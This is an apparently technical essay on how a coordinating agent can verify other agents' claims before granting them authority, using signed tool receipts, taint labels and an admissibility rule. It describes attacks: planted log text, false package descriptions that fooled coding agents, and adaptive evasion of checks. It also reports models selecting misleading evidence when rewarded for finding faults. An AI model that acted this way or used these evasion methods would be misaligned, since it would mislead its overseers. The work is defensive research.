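### Two minutes to decide

Suppose the coordinator has two minutes to respond to the deployment agent's request. It can check the agent's track record in a few seconds, but that covers mostly routine releases and no fault like this one, so the coordinator leaves its estimate at 0.39. It asks the security agent, which runs on a different model, to diagnose the outage from the release record and the error log without seeing the deployment agent's message.

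The database agent prepares two test orders, one in each format. The deployment agent gives the new-format order a 95% chance of going through and the old-format order a 5% chance. The network agent gives both orders a 5% chance. After 90 seconds, the new-format order goes through and the old-format order fails. Both agents gave the old-format order the same chance, so its failure doesn't help to choose between them. But the deployment agent gave the new-format order's success 19 times the probability that the network agent did, so it clearly wins the comparison.

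The coordinator still has to allow for causes that neither agent named. Suppose this pair of results is 90% likely if the deployment agent's diagnosis is right and 25% likely if it is wrong, since an intermittent fault might let one order through by chance. The probability that the diagnosis is right then rises from 0.39 to 0.70. Suppose instead that the new-format order had failed, and that this pair of results was 10% likely if the diagnosis was right and 75% likely if it was wrong. The probability would then have fallen from 0.39 to 0.08.

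The security agent then names the same cause. If wrong agents share a wrong diagnosis half the time, this agreement multiplies the odds by 3, raising the probability to 0.87. That is below the 0.90 the coordinator needs when a wrong repair would cost 90, but above the 0.80 it needs when the cost is 40. Text planted in the release record could have misled both agents into the same diagnosis, but it could not have made the test order go through.

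The deployment agent could have done that, because it installs the software that handles checkout. The coordinator should therefore confirm with the payment provider that the test payment arrived, and have the database agent check how the software handled the order. But if an attacker had used the deployment agent to damage the table, the claim would still pass every check. The coordinator should not give the deployment agent write access in that case, even though the diagnosis is correct.

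## Evidence with a checkable origin in place of asserted knowledge

In the two-minute check, the coordinator had to arrange a test for each of the deployment agent's claims. A different allocation rule shifts more of that work to the agent seeking authority. An agent that escalates (asks for authority it does not normally have) must submit evidence that the coordinator can check. The coordinator disregards anything the agent writes about its own knowledge, experience or confidence.

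Under this rule, the coordinator has to find out whether the orders table is damaged and whether the damage is stopping the checkout, instead of estimating which agent is best informed. An agent with little expertise can supply the evidence as well as an expert can if it runs the right query. The drawback is that an agent with a correct diagnosis but no records to show gets no authority. It is in the same position as Grossman's ulcer doctor, who cannot fit years of training into a short conversation.

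The coordinator must also be able to check where the evidence came from, because an agent can make up text that looks like a log entry.

### How a tool receipt works

A receipt is a signed record, made by something other than the claimant's model, that a particular tool call or action took place. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which the runtime makes the receipts. The runtime is the ordinary software around a language model that carries out the tool calls the model asks for. In the shop, the procedure would have six steps:

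1. The deployment agent's model asks for a tool call, such as a search of the error log for failed checkouts. The model has no connection to the log itself.
2. The runtime carries out the search.
3. The runtime computes a hash of the search terms and another of the full result, adds some details, and signs the record with a key that the model cannot reach.
4. The runtime stores the receipt and gives the model the result and the receipt's number.
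5. The model writes its message. It attaches a receipt number to each factual sentence and labels the sentence as, for example, a direct observation, an inference or a statement that something is absent.
6. A separate program looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the sentence with the recorded result. If a receipt number does not exist, the agent has cited a call that never happened.

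A hash is a short value computed from some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given record, so it reveals any later change to the record.

| Field | Example | What the program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number | A unique identifier | Whether the cited call took place |
| Tool name | Error-log search | Whether the agent used the tool it names |
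| Input hash | Fingerprint of the search terms | Whether these were the terms the agent searched for |
| Output hash | Fingerprint of the full result | Whether anyone has changed the result since |
| Result count | 212 | Numbers in the agent's message |
| Facts | First failure at 13:46 | Names, times and other details |
| Time and duration | 14:02, 150 milliseconds | Whether the call belongs to this incident |
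| Signature | A code computed with the secret key | Whether the runtime made the receipt |

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature in the published formula covers only the receipt number, tool name, two hashes and time. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could alter the count or the facts unnoticed, unless the program recomputes them from the full result.

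NabaOS also signs its receipts with an HMAC, which uses the same key to make and check signatures. If the coordinator checked the receipts itself, it would need that key, and an attacker who took over the coordinator could forge them. Other systems sign with a private key and check with a public one, so anyone can check a receipt without being able to make one.

### Detection rates and running cost

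Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of deliberately inserted error.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as an observation | 82.3% |
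| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error are equally common and their detection rates average only 87%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Asking the model the same thing twice and flagging any differences took 3 to 5 seconds, caught 45% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12% of the correct responses.

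These rates are weak evidence about attackers. Basu made the errors by altering correct responses, and the check for disguised inferences relies partly on the model labelling its own sentences honestly. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the labels, depending on the model, and NabaOS treated the rest as unsupported. An attacker could label every inference as an observation, but it still could not produce a receipt for a call that never took place.

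A zero-knowledge proof, the alternative in Basu's title, lets someone prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private details. For a language model, this takes minutes per request and proves only that a particular model produced the text. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signature that takes less computation and ties a model's output to the request it answered, but states that this does not prove the output true. Either method would give the coordinator strong evidence that the deployment agent's model wrote the diagnosis, but that is not in dispute.

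### Who signs, and who must be trusted

An attacker who takes over the computer that runs the deployment agent may get the runtime's key as well. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore describes a system, Sello, in which the called service signs the receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log whose past entries nobody can change without detection. If a thief steals a service's key, the owner decides which receipts to reject by when the log added them, because the thief could backdate the time written in a receipt.

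Making a Sello receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log. The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The shop could make its own database server sign receipts, but it would have to persuade the payment provider to do the same.

A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. The deployment agent might cite a real database query from last month's outage to support a statement about today's. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EC-Agent, which computes a single hash over the exact words of a claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps the agent had taken. Replacing any one of these changes the hash. The researchers swapped parts between records 1,280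 times, and EC-Agent caught 1,275 of the swaps. When they moved only the claim, EC-Agent caught 99% of the swaps, compared with 18% for a citation and a separate execution log, or 23% when these also had a shared run number. Making a record, checking it and later replaying the check took a total of about 2 milliseconds.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps the signing key out of the agent's process. A separate program stands between the agent and its tools, signs a receipt for each call and removes the key from the settings that the tools can read. The system sorts information into seven categories by origin and has no signing function for two of them: text the model wrote and untrusted text from tools. An agent can therefore write "I have verified the damage" but cannot get that sentence signed. In tests, the system blocked all 100 attempts to store unsigned or wrongly signed statements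 in an agent's memory.

Epistemic Guard also checks whether an agent's message matches its receipts, but less reliably. It classified 93.2% of 250 test messages correctly. On 60 messages from agents using live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 false claims of a completed action but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest messages. Six false alarms involved tool names the system did not recognize, and the other seven involved sentences of the form "attempted this, but failed". Having agents fill in a form with a receipt number beside each statement could prevent many of these errors, because it leaves less prose to interpret.

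| System | Who makes the record | What the decider must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | The agent's runtime | The runtime, its key and the tools | An attacker who controls the runtime can forge receipts |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | The service and the list of service keys | A service may help the attacker, and a call to a service that does not take part leaves no receipt |
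| EC-Agent | The software that runs the agent | That software and its record of what the agent saw | A false record produces a valid hash |
| Epistemic Guard | A program between the agent and its tools | The operating system, the program and the software that starts it | The agent may reach a tool by another route, or a tool may return false results |

Moving the signature to another party changes whom the coordinator has to trust, but the coordinator always has to assume that someone is honest. *CATP* (2026), which describes signed records of permission decisions, notes that a receipt cannot prove on its own that the computer issuing it was honest. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) found that proof checks reject invalid signatures but accept false claims from a compromised signer.

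A claim that the agent cannot reach the key also needs testing. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a software pipeline that rejected forged, outdated and altered receipts in drills, but no drill tested whether an agent could reach the program that checked them. The listed receipt fields also left out the version of the policy in force, so an agent could present an old approval after the rules had changed.

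### Planted data and the tracking of untrusted content

A receipt for a log search proves that the log contained certain text, not that the text is true. If an outsider planted the diagnosis in the error log, the deployment agent can cite it with a valid receipt. The coordinator therefore needs to know which parts of the agent's message depend on text that outsiders could write.

Security researchers do this with taint tracking, which labels untrusted data and everything derived from it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists several versions for agents, including CaMeL, which separates the plan an agent follows from the data it reads, and Fides, which enforces labels while the agent runs.

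*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) builds trust labels into the software layer that carries every tool call. When a tool extracts text from an encoded file, such as an image, the layer attaches a signed "untrusted" label to it. Anything the agents derive from that text, including messages to one another, gets the same label. Before a critical action, the layer checks its own record of where the inputs came from, because a compromised agent could present a valid label that belongs to other data.

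In tests with 24 hidden instructions, every attack succeeded without a defence, 62.5% succeeded against each of two text filters, and none succeeded against the labels. This protection holds only if every tool call goes through the layer. Because the labels also blocked honest work, agents at first completed only 67% of legitimate tasks. The figure rose to 100% after the researchers added an audited procedure for declaring particular data trusted.

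The shop would need such a procedure too. Diagnosing an outage nearly always involves reading the error log, so the label would soon cover everything the deployment agent wrote and block every request. The coordinator could instead use the label to identify statements that need a second source. If, according to the log, order 4,182 caused the outage, the database agent can look up that order's format, a field that customers cannot write to. The coordinator can then rely on the database record instead of the log.

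Labels are harder to maintain when a model rewrites text or merely acts on it. For example, the deployment agent might read a planted warning about the orders table and decide to inspect that table first, but its final message may contain no trace of the warning. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for three kinds of connection: similar meaning in different words, influence on a choice, and information that an agent stored in memory and used later. It detects influence on a choice by assessing whether the agent would have acted the same way with the suspicious text removed or replaced.

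On 400 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, 92% of the connections NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. Its combined score was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for Fides. NeuroTaint examines a log after the event, so it does not block an action as it happens. But a request for authority comes before the dangerous action, and the analysis takes about a quarter of a second per execution on average, so the coordinator could perhaps run it on the deployment agent's log before deciding.

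### Selected evidence

Authentic records can still mislead if the claimant chooses which ones to show, as with the twenty log lines picked to fit a diagnosis. In an example from *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a summary that mentions a supplier's passed safety inspections but omits its slow repairs could change a buyer's decision without containing anything false.

Suppose a database query supports a diagnosis 95% of the time if the diagnosis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the coordinator chooses one query and the result is favourable, the probability that the diagnosis is right rises from 0.39 to 0.86. If the deployment agent instead runs 20 independent queries of this kind and submits only the best result, it will have a favourable result to show 88% of the time even when its diagnosis is false. A favourable result then raises the probability only to 0.42, although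 every receipt the coordinator sees is genuine in both cases.

*The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) shows that the choice of evidence given to a verifier can lead it to a wrong verdict. The paper tests a program that judges whether a set of candidate equations can explain some data. The program receives only a numerical summary of the data, chosen from twelve options. The choice of summary varied, while the data, the equations and the program stayed the same. In 1,500 cases, the set contained the correct equation. When the summary chosen was always the one that scored highest under a rule rewarding decisive verdicts, the program wrongly rejected the set in all 1,500.

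Three Claude models then chose the summary themselves. They caused between 2 and 7 wrong verdicts in 180 cases when told to be accurate, and 179 or 180 when told to report missing physics. In separate prompts, Opus 4.8 named one summary the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. In 175 of those 188, it had chosen that same summary when its goal was to report missing physics. An agent whose instructions reward it for finding a database fault might select evidence the same way, even if nobody has attacked it.

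Requiring four summaries to agree reduced the errors to 3 in 1,800 cases but left 362 cases undecided. Always using the same detailed summary produced 41 errors and left 317 undecided. On a second set of 900 cases, that detailed summary was right every time, while the agreement rule left 255 undecided. For the shop, this suggests that the engineers should choose the standard queries in advance. A claimant could add queries but not replace the standard ones.

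The coordinator should also see the evidence that the claimant left out. NabaOS makes one receipt for every tool call, so its records would show all 20 queries even if the deployment agent cited only one. Sello gives less assurance because, as Figuera notes, a log operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) recommends labeling every exported set of records as complete or incomplete, and defaulting to incomplete when the system cannot determine which it is.

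To detect a missing record, the decider needs a list of the records that should exist. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes sufficiency, whether the records are enough to recompute a claim, from coverage, whether they are all the records the experimenter promised. In one test, the researchers committed to a signed list of 30 simulated transactions before running any of them. When they withheld one receipt, the checking program returned "inconclusive coverage". Ordinary signed receipts were not sufficient for any of the twelve claims the researchers considered, because they lacked information such as the buyer's private valuation.

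The coordinator could commit to a similar list when an incident starts, covering the release record, the count of completed payments, a random sample of orders and an attempt to restore the earlier release. The coordinator would then notice if a claimant skipped an item, but no list written in advance can include every fact that matters in an anomaly.

### Wrong conclusions from genuine records

An agent can still draw a wrong conclusion from complete and authentic evidence. *Actions with Receipts* therefore checks whether a record is intact separately from whether it supports the claim. In one experiment, EC-Agent rejected all 144 records that the researchers had tampered with, but its simplest test of support, which looks for shared words, accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. On a separate set of 384 pairs of claims and passages, the word test accepted 32% of the unsupported claims,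 while a stricter test that looked for conflicts accepted 7%.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful social-media posts so that a reader might infer a link that no post established. In a case about a Sydney café siege, reports of hostages appeared near a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of such conclusions. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted or another model reviewed the reasoning. Adding a verification step that checked whether any single post directly supported the conclusion raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

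The deployment agent's diagnosis has the same structure. A release went out at 13:40 and errors began at 13:46, but neither fact establishes that the release caused the errors.

Agents can also have evidence against their own diagnosis and fail to use it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes agents that ran experiments to identify a hidden fault. In 91% of sessions, the agent saw evidence that distinguished the true fault from an alternative before giving its diagnosis, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were right. One agent got three results that counted against a suspected cause, ran 14 more experiments and still blamed that cause, an error that a check of its receipts would not have caught.

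Missing evidence does not reliably stop agents either. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) made one decisive record unavailable in 43 test cases. The three agents then acted less often, but still did so in about half of the cases they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting. A program rather than a language model should therefore refuse requests that lack a required receipt.

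### The deployment agent's escalation packet

An agent submits its evidence in a form called an escalation packet. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a similar form that agents at the company Westermo fill in after failed software tests. It has fields for the root cause, confidence, evidence, reasoning steps, assumptions and limitations. The shop could use this form without the confidence field and require a source for every item of evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program enforces such a requirement by rejecting any item without a valid source reference before anyone considers whether the item is true.

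Suppose the deployment agent in the checkout incident submits the following packet with its request for write access. The agent cannot read the orders table, so the database server ran the order search for it and signed the receipt.

| Statement | Receipt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I know this release better than any other agent." | None | Ignored |
| "I installed the release at 13:40." | Installation tool | Passes |
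| "The error log blames the release for leaving orders in two formats." | Log search | Passes as a description of the log, with an "untrusted" label |
| "Ten orders are in the old format." | Order search | Passes, but the search asked only for orders in the old format |
| "No checkout failed before the release." | Log search | Fails, because the search covered only the time after 13:40 |
| "I restored the earlier release, and it did not help." | Restore tool | Fails, because the tool rejected the request before running it |
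| "The mixed formats are stopping the checkout." | Log and order searches | Fails, because the receipts do not show the cause |
| "I am 95% confident." | None | Ignored |

Without receipts, the statements about the log search and the restore tool would have been the most persuasive in the packet. The first makes the release look like the cause because of the timing, and the second rules out the safer repair. Both could be honest mistakes, since an agent may forget that its search had a start time or treat a rejected request as a failed repair. Epistemic Guard would expose the second mistake because its receipts show whether a call ran and failed or never ran.

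The coordinator should not average these results into a score. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) computes such a score for incident reports by several specialist agents. It weights each statement by type, so that something a tool observed counts for more than an inference. In the simplest case, the score is the weight of the supported statements divided by the weight of all statements. A report that scores at least 0.80 goes ahead, one between 0.65 and 0.80 needs rewriting, and one below 0.65 needs further investigation.

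If an observation has a weight of 1 and an inference a weight of 0.6, then five supported observations and one unsupported diagnosis score 5 / 5.6, or 0.89. The report would pass even though its only statement about the cause had no support. Giving inferences a lower weight would raise the score further. An attacker could also raise it by adding true but irrelevant observations. The coordinator should instead require support for every statement the request depends on.

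By that standard, the packet does not justify write access. The coordinator can tell the deployment agent to restore the earlier release properly, which it already has permission to do. Meanwhile, the database agent can draw random samples of failed and completed orders from the same hour. If the old format is equally common in both, it probably isn't stopping the checkout. If it appears almost only among the failed orders, the diagnosis becomes much more likely, and the two test orders from the earlier check can show whether the format itself causes the failures.

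If the coordinator passes the packet on, each statement should keep its result and its source. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a format that stores a claim's wording separately from its source, its evidence and the agents that have handled it. In five-step chains, this format led to fewer unsupported additions than plain text did. With plain text, the next agent might read only that ten orders are in the old format, and not that the deployment agent had searched specifically for such orders.

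## Deciding which agent may assert what

The receipts in an escalation packet show which searches an agent ran and what they returned, but not whose word the coordinator should accept when an agent makes a claim about a system that another agent looks after. The shop's engineers can decide this before an incident by giving each agent standing on certain subjects. Standing is a speaker's entitlement to make a given claim about a subject, and it does not depend on whether the claim is true. For example, the database agent might have standing on the contents of the orders table, and the deployment agent on which release is running.

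### "Says" and "controls"

Authorization logics are formal languages that let a program work out whether to grant a request. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, separate two questions that such a program must answer: who is speaking, and whom to trust. They write "A says s" when A makes the statement s. A can be a user, a machine or a cryptographic key, and s can be a command, such as "delete this file", or an assertion. "A controls s" is a stronger relation:

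A controls s = if A says s, then s

A server that accepts "A controls s" treats s as true, or obeys it if it is a command, whenever A asserts it. In this logic, the access list for a command lists everyone who controls it.

*DKAL* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2007) builds the same distinction into the rules of an authorization language. If q says something to p, then p learns only that q said it. To learn the thing itself, p must also trust q on that matter. A revised version, *Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2008), gives the example of Alice, who wants to download an article. An online store tells her that she may, but at that point she knows only that the store said so. She can conclude that the download is allowed only once the article's publisher, which she trusts on this question, tells her that it trusts the store.

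When the deployment agent says that the release damaged the orders table, the coordinator likewise learns only that the agent said so. By adding "I know this release better than any other agent", the agent is asking to move from "says" to "controls", so that the coordinator accepts its diagnosis of the table as true.

An agent should not be able to gain authority over a subject just by claiming it. Abadi and colleagues considered but chose not to adopt a general rule that would let every speaker decide who else may speak with its authority. If the speaker were a group, any member could use the rule to add new members. Similarly, an agent that could decide whose word counts could give itself authority over any subject.

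### A false sentence in a package description

In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested what happens when an agent treats an assertion as fact. A coding agent had to add one software package to a project and could choose between two entries in a public registry. In one pair, the registry's own data clearly favoured connreef, which had been updated 14 months more recently than its rival, poolwarden, and had 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's publisher had falsely claimed in the package description that poolwarden was the maintained successor to connreef, and that connreef now received only security fixes. The agent installed poolwarden and gave the description as its reason.

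The publisher of poolwarden had used its own account and the ordinary publishing page, and its text contained no instruction. A program can't check whether connreef was really frozen without knowing its maintainers' plans, which no registry records. But the registry does record who publishes each package, so a program can easily check whether poolwarden's publisher is entitled to speak for connreef.

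The researchers built 24 pairs of packages across four registries and made three versions of each, varying how strongly the registry's data favoured the honest package. In these 72 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package every time, and GPT-OSS-120B chose it 59 times. In 180 control cases without the false sentence, neither model made that mistake.

Thirteen other models varied widely in how often they fell for the sentence, with an average of 51%. GPT-5.5 never did in 24 cases, Grok 4.3 did in 4% of its 72, and Mistral Nemo did in 88%. Claude Opus 5 fell for it in 42% of 24 cases, more often than several smaller models. When Opus 5 had to call an installation tool instead of just naming its choice, it chose the attacker's package in 60% of 72 cases, while GPT-5.5 again never did. A designer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be safe.

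### Four places for a check

Louck and colleagues sorted twelve published defences by what each one checks. All twelve belong in the first three rows of the table.

| What the defence checks | What it finds in the false sentence |
|---|---|
| Origin: did the text arrive through an approved channel? | Nothing wrong, since a real publisher wrote it in its own entry |
| Influence: how much did the text change the decision? | A large influence, but honest descriptions should influence the choice too |
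| Alignment: does the action serve the user's goal? | Nothing wrong, since the user wanted a package and got one |
| Subject: may this speaker make claims about this subject? | A claim about a package that belongs to someone else |

CaMeL, one of the defences that check origin, shows the difficulty. The user says only "add one dependency", so the package's name has to come from the registry. CaMeL comes with no policies for the registry, so Louck and colleagues wrote their own. A strict policy that treated anything from a search as untrusted made CaMeL refuse all 348 honest tasks. A policy that accepted each publisher as the source of its own package's name stopped none of the attacks.

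AttriGuard weakens a piece of evidence to test its influence, checking whether the agent would still act the same way. It stopped 7 of the 131 attacks that had worked on the two main models, and it disturbed 24 of 348 honest choices. Its designers had deliberately excluded cases where the evidence is supposed to determine the action, such as an instruction to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not.

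A defence that looks for hidden instructions will miss a false statement of fact, which contains none. PARSE, for example, scores each sentence by how much it reads like a command and keeps the low-scoring ones word for word. A false statement of fact gets a low score, so PARSE keeps it.

### The admissibility rule

The check that Louck and colleagues propose reads the text of one entry and the publisher's identity as the registry recorded it. It does not use the rival's description, the user's request or the agent's reasoning. A language model breaks the text into claims, and each claim has four parts:

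- s, the speaker
- u, the subject, which is the package the claim is about
- p, the kind of statement, such as a maintenance state
- v, the value, such as "frozen"

Software that extracts claims from prose can already find the last three. It usually misses the speaker, since a sentence rarely names its own author, but the registry can supply that. A program then applies a rule:

ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) is true if s = u or if s is in AUTHORITY(p), and false otherwise.

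AUTHORITY(p) is the set of speakers the platform has designated to make statements of kind p. In the example, s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is the maintenance state and v is "frozen". The claim is inadmissible because the speaker is not the subject and no registry designates one publisher to announce the state of another's package. The value v does not affect the result, so the claim would be inadmissible even if connreef really were frozen.

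Once the four parts are known, the rule is a simple lookup, so persuasion can't change its result. The errors come from the language model that reads the prose. A second model, which marks the offending sentence for removal, initially followed the coding agent's task because it appeared in the text being examined. After the researchers told the model to ignore the task, it started deleting the user's own criterion for choosing a package. The researchers fixed this by separating the task from the data.

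### Why naming the speaker was not enough

A simpler defence would be to tell the agent who is speaking and let it judge. Louck and colleagues tested several versions of this defence on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Treatment of the descriptions | Attacks that still worked, out of 72 | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Present each one as a statement by its publisher | 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that claims about other packages are unchecked | 51 | 9.3% |
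| Mark the false sentence and say it must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
| Remove the false sentence | 0 | 2.6% |

Naming the speaker stopped none of the attacks. In one reply, the model repeated that the attacker's documentation "explicitly states" that the rival had been retired, and then reasoned as if that were established. The model knew that someone had made the claim, which is the information Gurevich and Neeman's first rule provides, but it took the second step of accepting the claim without any grounds for trust.

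Marking the sentence worked much better. But the platform has to add the mark, and when the attack still succeeded, the model treated the claim as if it came from the platform. In one reply, the model described the mark as the registry's warning about the honest package.

A valid signature on the attacker's package made little difference. The attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved only who had published the package. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) makes the same point about messages between agents, since an agent can sign a false message with its own key.

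The researchers recommend removing a sentence only when the admissibility rule has flagged the entry. On the two main models, this stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. On the other thirteen models, 44 of 426 such attacks still worked. In 28 of those cases, the models chose the attacker's package even after the whole description was removed, so the choice had another cause. One model often mistook the earlier of two dates for the later one. The researchers had predicted that attacks would survive on at most one of the thirteen models, but they survived on seven.

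### False alarms and evasions

To measure false alarms, Louck and colleagues ran the check on 645 pairs of real package descriptions and product listings, and it flagged 6 (0.9%). Three of the five flagged package descriptions really did make claims about another package, such as being faster, and the other two were flagged because of errors in matching names. A different language model flagged about as many entries, but the two models agreed on only 2 of the 8 that either one flagged. Switching models may therefore change which entries are flagged more than it changes the rate of false alarms.

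If one pair in 1,000 contained an attack and the check caught every attack, only about one flag in ten would be for an attack. This may be acceptable when a flag only removes a sentence. But package descriptions are short, so even one sentence can be a large loss. When the researchers removed sentences from honest entries, the affected descriptions retained between 28% and 42% of their text.

The check flagged all 72 attacks, but the researchers had written each one as a claim about a rival, which is what the check detects. It also flagged 89 of 90 false claims from an earlier study of shopping agents. Louck and colleagues present these claims as another group's work, but according to their reference list, they wrote that study too.

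The more informative test used an adaptive attacker, a language model that knew how the check worked and wrote 30 templates for getting past it and a second, simpler check. Nearly all got past both, 27 of them every time. But the 29 templates that the researchers then tried on GPT-OSS-120B changed only 6 of 348 decisions (1.7%). To avoid making a claim about the rival, the attacker had to use hints too vague to persuade the agent. Attributing the false claim to an unnamed third party preserved most of its effect, but the check flagged it in all 72 cases. The vague hints might work better on a more suggestible model.

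The rule misses two published attacks by design. In ToolHijacker, the attacker optimizes the description of its own tool, so the speaker and the subject are the same and the claim is admissible. This gap matters a great deal for claims of expertise. In the Criteria Attack, the attacker plants a criterion for making the choice, which is not a claim about any of the options.

### Who may assert what in the checkout incident

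Applying standing to incidents is an untested extension of this work, and the shop would need to change the admissibility rule before using it. The published rule gives agents general permission to make claims about themselves, so the deployment agent's claim "I know this release better than any other agent" would be admissible. The shop should drop that permission and rely only on AUTHORITY(p), a list that its engineers write before any incident.

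| Statement | Who may assert it | What happens if the deployment agent asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Which release is running, and since when | Deployment agent | The coordinator accepts it if a receipt supports it |
| Which formats the orders table contains | Database agent | It becomes a question for the database agent |
| Whether the shop can reach the payment service | Network agent | It becomes a question for the network agent |
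| Which accounts have logged in | Security agent | It becomes a question for the security agent |
| How many payments have gone through | Payment provider | It becomes a question for the provider |
| Whether there is an emergency | Monitoring program | Nothing, since the monitor takes its own measurements |
| What is causing the outage | No single agent | It becomes a hypothesis to test |
| Which agent understands the outage best | No agent | The coordinator ignores it |

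The deployment agent may assert that it installed the release, but not that the orders table contains two formats. The coordinator therefore records the statement about formats only as the deployment agent's claim and asks the database agent which formats the table contains. If the database agent finds both, the coordinator can accept that the formats are mixed. It uses the two test orders to determine whether the mixed formats are stopping the checkout.

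A program should do this sorting before the coordinator's language model reads the message. Otherwise the coordinator might read that "the deployment agent says the table is damaged" and reason as if the damage were real, as Gemini did with the package descriptions. The program could withhold the sentence, ask the database agent a neutral question and give the coordinator the answer. Such a program would be easier to write if agents reported facts in a form with separate fields for subject, kind of statement and value. The form would also make it hard for an agent to slip a claim about the table into a sentence about the release.

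The database agent must also run its own query on the table. If it repeated what the deployment agent had told it, the deployment agent would in effect control statements about the table. Gurevich and Neeman's language addresses this problem with a kind of trust that the recipient may not pass on, and that applies only to statements based on the speaker's own knowledge. The shop could enforce the same condition by requiring a receipt for the database agent's query.

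An agent with standing to make a claim can still make a false one. An attacker who controlled the database agent could report a healthy table as damaged, and the rule would allow the report. But an attacker who controlled only the deployment agent could no longer have its description of the table accepted as fact. The list does not help if the attacker really has damaged the table, so the shop still needs the rule that refuses new powers to an agent whose recent actions might have caused the fault.

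### Reports from agents without standing

Such a rule can silence an outsider who has noticed a real problem. Louck and colleagues consider this the most serious risk in using their check. If one package's maintainer warned that another package had a security hole, the check would flag the warning even if it were true. The researchers suggest adding recognized security teams to AUTHORITY(p) for such warnings.

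That helps when the platform can predict which agents will have something useful to say. But in an anomaly, the useful observation may come from an unexpected agent. The network agent might notice that the database's replies have been slightly shorter since 13:40, which could mean that a field is missing from new orders. It isn't authorized to make claims about the table, but it may have found the only clue, and nobody would investigate if a program deleted its remark as inadmissible.

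Any agent may raise a question, but an agent needs authority to settle it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to an assistant in a team's chat channel that has promised Alice it will book a room. Only Alice, or someone whom she or the company's policy names, can release the assistant from that promise. Her manager cannot do so merely by outranking her. But anyone may report that the room will be closed that day, because the report is evidence, not a decision. The assistant should check the report before it drops the promise.

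Language models often skip that check. When a colleague said that the promised action was impossible, four of the six models that Wei and colleagues tested used the available checking tool in at most 35% of runs. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, used it in 65%. A shop that relied on its coordinator to check outsiders' reports would therefore miss some true reports and act on some false ones. The program that sorts the statements should start each check itself.

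Models did better with a written rule about who may decide. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a promise on an unauthorized person's word, without asking Alice, 28% of the time. Adding a paragraph on who could cancel a request cut that rate to 1%, and cut Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 64% to 21%. The table of who may assert what is therefore worth putting in the coordinator's instructions as well. However, these results concern permission, and a model that can follow a rule about who may cancel a request may still be persuaded by a false statement of fact.

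Letting any agent start an inquiry gives an attacker a way to waste time. If each question takes the database agent five seconds, a hundred false reports would occupy it for more than eight minutes. The program could merge questions about the same subject and limit how many each agent may have open at once. The limit could delay a true report. But each agent would have its own limit, so an attacker who controlled the deployment agent could not use up the network agent's share.

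The agent with standing should not be able to dismiss a report with a bare denial. If the database agent could simply answer "the table is fine", an error in that agent or an attack on it would be enough to get the network agent's observation dismissed. The database agent should instead return the result of a query that addresses the report, here by checking whether recent orders lack a field that earlier ones have. A query showing that every order is in the new format would be accurate but would not answer the network agent's question.

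## Fixed ceilings on the authority an agent can gain

If an attacker uses the deployment agent to damage the orders table, the agent's report of the damage is true, so checking its knowledge and evidence will not stop the agent. The shop therefore needs a limit on authority that holds even when the coordinator fully trusts a dangerous agent.

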